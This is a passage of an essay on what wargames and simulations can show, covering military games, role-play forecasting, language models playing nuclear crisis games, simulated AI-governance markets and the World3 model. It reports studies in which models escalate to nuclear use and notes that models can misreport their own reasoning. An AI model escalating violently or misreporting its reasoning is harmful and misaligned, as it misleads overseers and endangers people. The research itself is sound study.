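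Statisticians have a simple formula for how much repeated observations are worth when they resemble each other. If the outcomes of any two games have a correlation of ρ (rho), then n games carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, thirty games are worth only about three, and a thousand would still be worth fewer than four. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI games, and 0.3 is only an illustration. But the formula shows why one game by designers with different views could be worth more than another thirty from the same family.

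Intelligence Rising is older than *AI 2027*, so the races in its games are somewhat better evidence, although many of its players belonged to the same small community of people concerned about AI. RAND, a research organisation with a long history in wargaming, has also run games. *Infinite Potential*, a report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues on a robot insurgency scenario, describes them. Agreement between these games and the AI Futures games would be stronger evidence, as long as the designers did not all start with the same picture of the race.

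### What a wargame can establish

Military wargamers have faced these problems for much longer. Rubel argues that a wargame can indicate what might happen and how causes might connect, but cannot prove that something will happen. He distinguishes games in which fixed rules determine every result from games in which umpires decide. With fixed rules, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to its causes, provided the rules describe combat well. In an umpired game, the organisers may need a certain situation to arise by a certain time, and the umpires then have to invent events that lead to it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel thinks it cannot show who would win.

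He also warns against counting how often something happens across games. Suppose two games both end with the loss of several ships of the same type. One game may have tested the ships' defences, while in the other the umpires sank them only to see how the staff handled the reports. One large military organisation gave more weight to findings that came up repeatedly, but it was collecting the comments of senior experts, and the same experts attended game after game. The list of recurring patterns from Intelligence Rising is open to a similar objection, because it rests on the recollections of the same three umpires.

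Some results do not depend on the umpire. In one exercise on homeland security, officials from an American state learned that federal help would not arrive after a disaster unless they formally requested it. In another game, the armed services found that none of them had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Anyone could check these facts outside the game. Players in a game about AI could similarly discover that two agencies each expect the other to inspect a dangerous system.

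Games may also involve real activity. If players use real communication systems to pass orders, their delays and misunderstandings are genuine, even though the battle is imaginary. Rubel accepts that organisers can treat records of these like data from an experiment. In an AI exercise, the time a government team takes to agree on a response might also be informative, but the damage the AI does in the meantime would not be.

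### Midway and the question nobody answered

In 1942 the Japanese navy held a war game to rehearse its attack on Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. During the game, American aircraft sank Japanese carriers, and the umpires reversed at least some of the losses. A few weeks later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle. People often cite the reversal as an example of umpires refusing to accept bad news.

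Rubel defends the umpires. In his account, a dice roll had given a hit to high-level bombers, which rarely hit ships, and the umpires were right not to let luck decide the game. He criticises the planners for apparently ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. Taking the question seriously would have meant admitting that their plan might not surprise the enemy. They did not even order more thorough searches of the area where the Americans turned out to be waiting.

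The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* gives a harsher version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what they later did, with similar results, and the umpire ruled the moves "impossible". Midway is weaker evidence about umpires than its fame suggests, because the two accounts are hard to reconcile and Rubel relies on a memoir by the Japanese officer Mitsuo Fuchida. According to Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014), the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully later re-examined other parts of Fuchida's story, including his claim that the Japanese were minutes from launching a strike of their own.

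Both versions agree that the game raised the possibility of an ambush and that the planners did not act on it. Whether the umpire judged the bombing correctly has little bearing on that. A good record of an AI exercise should likewise include the moves the umpire disallowed and the questions the organisers dropped.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known modern dispute concerns Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in the summer of 2002 that cost $250 million. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes it as the most ambitious and costly military simulation up to that time. It combined computer simulation with live forces and was designed to test new ways of fighting. The head of the command that ran it had called it "the key to military transformation", according to *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002).

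Paul Van Riper, a Marine Corps general, led the opposing force, Red. He avoided electronic communications that the American side, Blue, could intercept, and in the first two days he sank a carrier battle group, according to We Are The Mighty's *A Marine Corps general led a fictional Iran against the US military*. The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that it took eleven years to get the Pentagon to release part of its internal assessment.

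The organisers had a good reason to refloat the ships. Much depended on the remaining events, so ending after two days would have wasted most of the exercise. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) accepts this but argues that the organisers ignored the evidence from the sinking that Blue's staff had failed to anticipate Red's simple tactics.

Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's freedom in the later events so that Blue would win. Blue's victory was therefore no evidence that its new methods worked. The most useful result was probably Blue's early defeat, which the organisers had not planned.

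The Red players also did things that no rule required. The officer commanding Red's southern forces hid parts of his plan from the ambassador playing Red's leader, and learned afterwards that the ambassador had been hiding things from him. This mistrust could not have appeared if a designer had represented Red as a single actor with one set of aims. Teams of two or three people in AI exercises may reveal similar divisions, which a model of "China" or "the company" as one decision-maker leaves out.

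### Islands the navy would need

Wargamers prefer to cite the US Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s. Many officers wanted to sail directly from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines if war broke out with Japan. The games repeatedly indicated that the fleet would first need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands. Rubel notes that supporters of the direct route still prevailed until the mid-1930s. In the Second World War, the Americans did advance through the Marshalls and Marianas.

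This is better evidence than Midway, since the lesson came up over many years and many of the players didn't want to hear it. Distance and fuel consumption are also easier to put into rules than the politics of an AI race. But people remember these games because one of their lessons turned out to be important. To know how reliable the games were, a historian would have to list all the lessons officers drew from them and count how many proved false.

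In the same college's 2000 Global War Game, players at the operational level had to act quickly to avoid heavy losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small group of experts playing the national leadership approved aggressive decisions unusually fast. The players attacked first and won, and the official assessment praised the speed that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the simulated leadership was so unrealistic that this conclusion was invalid. Organisers of an AI exercise could make the same error if they let a player acting as president approve the takeover of a company in five minutes and then report that governments can act in time.

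### Can role-players predict real decisions?

The history of wargaming consists mostly of anecdotes, but forecasting researchers have tested role-play more systematically. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined new results with those from *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002). Green gave people disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked them to choose what had happened from a short list. Some students simply used their judgement, as did experts in game theory. Other students acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green counted their decision as their forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

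| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers argue over investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
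| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)^8, or 0.4 per cent. The most common answer from role-play was right in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be, and their median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and only 40 per cent for role-play.

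Nothing suggests that the game theorists built formal models of the conflicts, and many spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast. The experiments therefore compare role-play with game theorists' intuition, and do not show how well game theory itself would predict the outcomes. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and Green could not show that they were typical.

Circularity is possible here too. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, so a list or a description could contain hints about the outcome. But the forecasters using the other methods received the same material, and hints should have helped them too, so hints are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

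The results are encouraging for AI exercises, but only on some questions. A negotiation between two companies over a joint safety test resembles Green's conflicts, because a few people have to reach a decision by bargaining. Organisers could ask several groups to act it out and take the most common result as a forecast. Role-play cannot forecast whether the AI the companies are testing is safe, because the players do not decide that. Green's students also played people much like those they might know, in disputes with familiar stakes, and did not need an umpire to tell them the state of the world two years later. Nobody has shown that role-play predicts a series of such decisions separated by an umpire's rulings.

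### Changing one condition across many groups

An organiser who wants to know what causes a race can design the game like an experiment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Elizabeth Bartels that includes "alternative conditions" games, which compare how people decide in different circumstances. Rubel accepts that simple games played many times can produce valid statistics. Researchers used one such game, Scud Hunt, to study command and control.

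For an AI exercise, the organisers might randomly assign groups to two versions of a briefing that differ only in whether each company can see how much safety testing its rival has done. This would test with human players a question on which Armstrong and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ. If the same umpires ran both versions from the same written rules, any difference in how much the companies tested would probably be due to whether they could see their rival's testing.

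The experiment would need many games. Suppose 70 per cent of groups race in one version and 40 per cent in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 40 groups for each version. Studying one condition would therefore take about 80 games, while Intelligence Rising was played 43 times in almost four years. A shorter game with fewer roles would make the experiment feasible, but it would leave out much of what makes a tabletop exercise interesting.

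Randomly assigning players to briefings would also leave in place any assumptions the briefings share. If both briefings promise the winner control of the world, the experiment can show only whether visible testing reduces racing among players who believe that promise. A second pair of briefings with a smaller prize could show whether the effect depends on the size of the prize.

### When teaching is a good defence

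Many organisers would reply that they never meant to produce evidence about the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game. Its designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Rehearsing the Future* defends tabletop exercises as a way to practise making judgements under time pressure and to uncover blind spots.

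This is a good answer when the organisers claim only that players practised something or thought of something new. A pilot can learn from a simulator in which the engine always fails without concluding that engines always fail. After the Warsaw game, one participant admitted that the animal welfare organisations had been badly unprepared. The players had also seen how much their movement depended on its charities keeping their tax status. They could check both points against their own plans and accounts, whether or not the rest of the scenario was plausible.

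The defence is weaker when the lesson is one of the game's own rules. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to teach players that progress might be faster than they had thought. The faster pace later proved more accurate than the designers' expectations, but players could not have known that from the game.

A strategy game fails altogether when its organisers present the endings as evidence for a policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise governments to explore the nationalisation of AI companies early, and they report that good outcomes almost always required coordination. Nationalisation may be an option worth studying, but the finding about coordination is a claim about what works, and in the game it depends on the safety rolls and on the umpires' rulings about treaties.

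The claim that these games teach their players also needs its own evidence. The umpires believe that players became more humble about their plans and more aware of cybersecurity, but these are impressions from conversations during and just after the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention separate research using surveys and interviews. A stronger test would randomly assign some officials to play and others to spend the same afternoon reading and discussing the briefing, then give both groups an unfamiliar AI crisis a few months later. If the players handled it no better, organisers could teach with the briefing and discussion instead of a game.

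## Language models in place of human players

Testing one change to a briefing could take about 80 tabletop exercises, so some researchers now use language models as players instead of people. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) estimates that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. A team at Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American defence research laboratory, imagines an AI testing thousands of variations of a commander's plans. With that many runs, a researcher can change one rule, or one sentence of the briefing, and see whether the ending changes.

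*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorts the games by how much freedom the players and the umpire have. Fixed rules bind both in chess, while in most tabletop exercises about AI the players can propose almost any move and the umpire can decide almost any outcome. Research has moved quickly towards games in which players describe their moves in ordinary language, but few studies have tried to automate games that give the umpire as much freedom as the players. In early experiments, off-the-shelf models also showed brittle reasoning, invented facts and broke rules.

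### New places for old assumptions

A prompt serves as a model's briefing, and the model may follow it more literally than a person would. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other officers played out a crisis near Svalbard against ChatGPT, which played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the organisers' prompt included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Over five turns, ChatGPT blocked inspectors, cut oil exports and invented legal claims, but it never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. Specialists on Russia found its behaviour more measured than the real Kremlin's.

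Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty and partly to the training of language models, which tend to give reasoned, consensus answers. The organisers' prompt therefore helped produce the restraint, so the game is not good evidence that Russia itself would be restrained. Wolfe suggests that future versions include triggers for volatile behaviour, such as a perceived humiliation. That might make the simulated Russia more realistic, but its outbursts would still reflect the designers' assumptions, as its restraint did in 2025.

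Training text brings in assumptions that no designer chose. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating the history in its training text. A thousand runs would have produced a thousand invasions, and that consistency would not have been evidence of whether invading made sense. For a model trained since 2025, the training text probably includes *AI 2027* and some of the arguments about it, so a race between simulated AI companies could be repetition too.

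A designer can try to control what the model draws on. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher describes giving a model a chosen collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames to explore possibilities rather than make predictions. This makes the model's sources easier to inspect, but the choice of documents is another assumption.

The available moves also matter. A model that has to pick from a list cannot propose a joint safety test if the designer left it off. If the model can write its own moves, a person or another model, possibly a copy of itself, has to decide what they achieve. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform on which language models can take over several parts of an open-ended wargame.

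Suppose the same model serves as both player and umpire, and its training has led it to assume that rivals break their agreements. As a player it will break one early, and as umpire it will rule that the other players' agreement has collapsed. The player's choice and the umpire's ruling then look like two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same assumption. Human umpires also share beliefs with their players, though seldom all of them. A designer can easily check for this problem by giving the same moves to a different model and comparing the rulings.

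### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

The best-known recent experiment of this sort is Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. The seven crisis scenarios, some with a deadline, included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

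Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear launch. The models saw a description of each option but not its position on the ladder.

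In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. About three-quarters of the games reached threats of strategic attack, which would use the largest weapons against an enemy's population. In a summary of the results, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne adds that models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even a minimal concession.

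A comparison with random play suggests that the absence of concessions is a stronger finding than the 95 per cent figure, which attracts more attention. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If three of the 30 options were nuclear strikes, players who chose at random would use at least one in about 96 per cent of games. That figure would fall to roughly 75 per cent because random players would sometimes surrender and end the game early. The models never made a concession, whereas random players would make one in 8 choices out of 30, or about 175 times over the whole tournament.

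One rule also pushed every game toward escalation. With a small probability, an accident replaced a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one, never a milder one. Accidents caused all but one of the few strategic attacks, so a count of those attacks mostly measures the effect of the designer's rule.

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2 was usually passive in open-ended games and lost every one it played against other models. With a deadline, it sometimes launched a sudden, massive nuclear attack, and it won 75 per cent of its games. Its overall record was six wins and six losses, which implies only four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

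### A crisis without a given objective

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate. Their game had two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. In the first case, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

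They suggest from this result that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets and not from the disposition of the models. They don't conclude this, because they had only three cases with a few runs each. Their game also had no specified goals and no menu, unlike Payne's, and they don't know which difference mattered. If "a few" means three, even nuclear use in all three runs with the objective and in none of the three without it would have a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck.

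Some escalation also follows almost directly from the objective, since a player who must settle a dispute on its own terms can't accept most compromises. The result on nuclear weapons is more informative, because the objective doesn't imply that the player will use them.

League and Dawson propose a direct test using one scenario and one fixed version of one model. The model would either move freely or pick from a list, and would either choose its own goal or be assigned one. Researchers would run all four combinations. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs, each combination would get 75, and a difference of 25 percentage points between two of them would usually show up. If assigning a goal raised escalation both with and without the list, then earlier studies would have measured the effect of their own instructions as much as the models' behavior. The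 result would apply only to the model tested, so they also propose repeating the test on others.

### The explanation from training text

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a rival explanation. Models learn from publicly available writing on nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats, commitment and resolve. Much less deals with ending a nuclear war after limited use, or with accepting defeat to avoid a larger one. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but admit that nobody can yet reason confidently about how models weigh such things.

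Training text alone can't easily explain why League and Dawson's players found a way out twice and then stopped finding one, since the models were presumably trained on the same text each time. But the two explanations can both be true. An objective might lead a model to try to win, and its training text might supply threats and strikes as the usual means.

Payne raises a third possibility, that the human feedback used to train models may itself encourage escalation in some circumstances. Earlier results complicate this explanation. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a wargame in which all five models tested showed some escalation. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

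Panda and Reddie also consider it a "category error" to treat games between AI models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. In their view, such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. League and Dawson agree that the games reveal little about people, but reply that governments will increasingly make decisions with the help of AI, so the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. Both positions rule out the common use of these games as forecasts of human behaviour. If models play the American president and the head of an AI company, the result does not forecast what those people would do unless someone has shown that the models choose as such people do.

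### Changing one thing at a time

Language models can play many games at little cost, so researchers can measure how much a prompt changes the results. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. When the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, all eight models escalated more. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near the baseline rate.

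Adl and Williams had predicted both directions. A player who hears that an ally may use coercion has more reason to resist, and one who hears about the law has more reason to respect it. The more useful finding is that the coercion prompt moved every model the same way. If framing has such a consistent effect, two published games may differ in escalation because their designers described the crisis differently, rather than because they used different models.

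Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied only the language. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, which faced no possible retaliation. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model made only one decision, in the tenth and last round. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that the country's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics. For two of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of 30 runs in which the model launched.

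| Position of the model's country | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Level | 93 | 17 | 100 | 93 |
| Winning easily | 40 | 0 | 100 | 97 |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, behaved much the same in both languages and launched in most runs. We can learn little from the launches, since Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The design can show which models hold back anyway, and whether a change that shouldn't matter, such as the language, affects them.

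A follow-up experiment added an instruction to reason in a particular language. With an English prompt, telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised launches in the easy-win position from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent concludes from the difference between 93 and 37 that the language of reasoning drives the effect, which is fair because both prompts contain the extra instruction. But 37 per cent is almost the same as the rate for the original English prompt. Adding the instruction to reason in English, which looks like a technicality, changed the rate by 53 points, more than the earlier switch to Japanese had in the same position.

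*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) points out that a stable tendency should not shift with how someone asks the question. GPT-5.2 meets that standard within Touchent's game, where it launched almost every time, but it mostly avoided escalation in Payne's open-ended games. The single decision in Touchent's game came in the final round, which resembles a deadline, so the two results may be consistent. Still, a researcher who had seen only one game would have badly misjudged the model's play in the other.

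*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) varies the rules instead of the wording. It puts seven models through a game with three agents and changes only the rule that decides who bears the consequences. The paper concludes that such rules, and not just the choice of model, affect how safely the agents behave. This broadly supports League and Dawson's suspicion about game design, but the agents can't communicate or form coalitions, and the game has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

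### How closely models match people

Before using models as substitutes for people, researchers can have both play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did this with a crisis between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that business students had received in four simulations run by American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States.

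In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This was about the same as chance, since each list had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

Part of the fall in agreement between the first and second rounds arose because the wildfire simulation, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round. It raised the first-round figures but was absent from the second-round ones. The comparison also didn't measure how often two groups of students would agree with each other. A second group might have disagreed with the first nearly as often as the models did, in which case the models would be little worse than other people as substitutes. Running each simulation with two groups of students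 would show how much agreement to expect.

The models' explanations in these student simulations were overwhelmingly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. Models in Payne's games made nuclear threats, and the contrast is another reason not to assume that AI has a single temperament. The two sets of simulations offered different choices, and their designers described different worlds.

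### Simulated societies

Language models can also replace the programmed agents in an agent-based model. Each agent receives a description of its situation and decides in words what to do, instead of following a rule such as "cut testing by a month after falling behind". Modelers then don't have to write every rule in advance, but the rules the agents follow are harder to find.

Agent-based models were already difficult to validate. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder because they are opaque, carry cultural biases and give answers that vary at random, as summarised in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Li, Das and Shirado observe in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) that researchers have mostly judged these simulations by whether the behaviour looks coherent or plausible. A fluent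 language model is likely to pass that test whether or not it is right.

Dave and colleagues also cite evidence that simulated actors vary less than real ones. Too little variation can reverse a result even if the average is correct. Suppose each of 100 companies will cut its safety testing once a certain number of others have done so. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, with one company at each number, the companies cut one after another until all have done so. If every company waits for 50 others, none ever cuts. The average threshold is almost the same in both cases, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference.

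Comparing predictions with outcomes has limits here too. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that a policy simulation has to show what would happen under several policies, but we can observe the results of only one. They set three conditions for using such simulations in important decisions: developers should not present simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, should involve the people they simulate, and should make it possible to trace who made each choice. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

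The demand for independent validation is easiest to apply to simulations of AI futures, where the designers often hold strong views about the outcome. Involving the people concerned is harder if the simulation covers everyone. Luo and colleagues also worry about accurate simulations, since a model that helps officials evacuate a crowd could help an attacker trap one.

### What officials could check

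Li and colleagues spent 16 months building a simulation with a university's emergency planning team. The team already knew about agent-based models but had not used them, partly because it doubted that they captured enough detail. The project came to focus on the graduation ceremony, which brings together thousands of students, relatives and staff. Over five rounds of design, the simulation grew to 13,000 agents that moved and communicated during various emergencies.

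The officials engaged seriously only when they could check the parts of the output they cared about against reality. Li and colleagues therefore recommend starting with scenarios that people can verify before moving on to emergencies. Rough early versions were also useful because they prompted officials to explain things about roles and relationships that nobody had written down. The finished simulation influenced how the university trained volunteers and planned evacuations.

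Officials adopted the simulation, which is evidence that they found it useful but doesn't show that an evacuation would go better. A simulation that reproduces an ordinary ceremony may still be wrong about a panic. This problem is larger for simulations of AI futures. Their designers could start with something checkable, such as how companies have responded to a rival's release, but would still have to assume that companies behave similarly when much more is at stake.

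### A simulated market for AI benchmarks

Dave and colleagues apply these methods to the governance of AI. Their simulation contains six AI developers, an organisation that tests their systems, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each of its 40 rounds represents a month. Language models make the strategic decisions for the organisations, such as how a developer divides its budget between research, safety and products. Fixed rules determine everything else, including how the customers behave.

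The simulation tests whether benchmarks work better if the tester keeps the questions and their weighting secret. It mainly measures the gap between a system's published score and how well the system satisfies customers. As a simplified example, suppose a system rates 0.9 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety. A benchmark that weights reasoning at 80 per cent and safety at 20 per cent gives it a score of 0.82. Customers who weight reasoning at 40 per cent and safety at 60 per cent get a value of 0.66, so the gap is 0.16. Some gap is therefore built into the weights, and Dave and colleagues acknowledge that their structure partly defines the gap.

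Moving to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on most of them but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. Dave and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for others to test, not a prediction about real benchmarks.

The program also has two useful checks. It keeps the true weights and abilities out of every prompt, so no language model can read the answer there. The whole simulation can also run on fixed rules, without language models. If a pattern appears in both versions, the language models were not needed to produce it, much as Janssen found that the Anasazi households were hardly needed to reproduce the valley's population.

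Dave and colleagues rely on the rule-based version for statistics because they could run it many more times. They use the language models mainly to cross-check the direction of results and to read the reasons that the simulated organisations give for their decisions. Those reasons can expose a confused prompt, but they are weaker evidence of why a model made its choice, since League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning. Changing one item in the prompt and rerunning the simulation is a more reliable test of whether that item mattered.

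## What later data did to the world models of the 1970s

The longest argument about whether a simulation merely returned its designers' assumptions began in 1972. That year four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, published *The Limits to Growth*. They had used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100, and they warned that population and industry would probably collapse within a century if growth continued unchanged. The book sold about ten million copies, and critics soon replied that the simulated collapse came from the designers' pessimism. More than fifty of the simulated years have since passed, so people can now compare the model's results with what happened.

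### Inside World3

Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, built a model called World2 for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, academics and officials. The club then commissioned his colleagues to develop it into a larger model, World3. Brian Hayes rewrote the World3 program line by line to see how it worked, and he describes it in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012).

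World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Of its roughly 150 equations, only 12 update stocks and 21 calculate flows. The rest link the sectors, and the designers had the most freedom in choosing these. A population can change only through births and deaths, but no such law determines how health care, food, pollution and crowding combine to set life expectancy. World3 multiplies the four effects and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding them instead could have given very different results. The equations also need more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

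Every stock changes by the same rule:

new stock = old stock + Δt × (inflow − outflow)

Industrial capital is a good example. According to Julien and Freeman (1974), in *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, World3 assumes that industry needs three units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, and that capital lasts 14 years on average. Suppose industry has 300 units of capital. It then produces 100 units a year, while about 21.4 units of capital wear out. If it invests 30 units of its output, a one-year step gives

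300 + 1 × (30 − 21.4) = 308.6.

A larger capital stock produces more, so if industry keeps investing the same share of its output, capital grows by about 2.9 per cent a year. But as resources run down, the simulated economy has to spend more to obtain them and has less left to invest. Once investment is too low to replace the capital that wears out, the stock shrinks and output falls, which reduces investment further.

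In the standard run, which continues the relationships of the past, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food production and population fall steeply. When the designers doubled the resources, industry grew for longer, but its pollution built up and ended growth a few decades later. *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 survey by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists other optimistic changes the designers tried, including strict pollution control, doubled farm yields and perfect birth control. No combination of technologies delayed the collapse beyond 2100.

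Some runs avoided collapse. In one, policies stabilised population and capital from 1975 and cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 levels. When the same policies began in 2000, they were too late to prevent collapse. Turner (2014) complains that three economists told readers of the New York Times in 1972 that every run ended in collapse.

### Which results the designers put in

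World3 is built on the assumption that growth must end. Its stock of resources can only fall, and *Major Global Modeling Studies* quotes a critic who said the only question was "when and how" the world would reach its limits. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) describes the same feature as a ranking of ways to develop, in which every path based on growth, whether capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse.

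The overshoot comes from delays in the model's responses, not from any single equation. Pollution does its damage years after factories release it, and population keeps growing after industry has peaked. With quicker responses, growth might level off gently. The overshoot does follow from the model's inputs, but the lengths of these delays were untested. Julien and Freeman, who belonged to a group of critics at the University of Sussex, called these lengths more or less arbitrary.

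The failure of doubled resources to help looks more surprising, but a much cruder model shows part of the reason. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at the present rate of use, and use grows by 3 per cent a year. After n years, total use is

(1.03^n − 1) / 0.03

times the present annual amount. This reaches 250 after 72 years. Doubling the resource extends its life only to 94 years, because by then each year's use is so large. Even cutting the amount needed per unit of output to a quarter overnight, which has the same effect as quadrupling the resource, extends it only to 116.

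The table shows how long the resource lasts if steady progress cuts the amount needed per unit of output by a fixed percentage every year.

| Yearly fall in resources needed | Original stock lasts | Doubled stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 years | 94 years |
| 1% | 91 years | 122 years |
| 2% | 129 years | 186 years |
| 3% | 283 years | 664 years |
| 4% | Forever | Forever |

At 4 per cent, each year's use is slightly smaller than the last, and total use never exceeds 89 times the present annual amount. To keep the original stock from running out, the rate must be at least about 3.3 per cent a year, just above the growth rate of demand. A slower rate only postpones exhaustion, though possibly for a very long time.

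### The Sussex group removes the collapse

World3's designers mostly treated new technology as a step change. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) quotes their later explanation that they built some kinds of progress into the model from the start, including better farming and the discovery of new resources. Others, such as recycling and pollution control, stayed off until the user switched them on at a chosen date.

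The group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit expected technology to keep improving. In 1973 it reran the model with changes in several sectors at once. It assumed that new technology would open up ocean resources, goods would last longer, people would recycle more, and governments would extend pollution control and raise food production. Population in the model then kept growing until at least 2150. Christopher Freeman wrote that adding enough progress throughout the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes".

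The progress had to be continuous and widespread. An improvement in one sector can let the economy grow until it reaches a limit in another, as happened when the designers doubled resources and pollution became the limit. If every sector improves faster than the demands on it grow, and by a wide enough margin, the economy reaches none of the limits.

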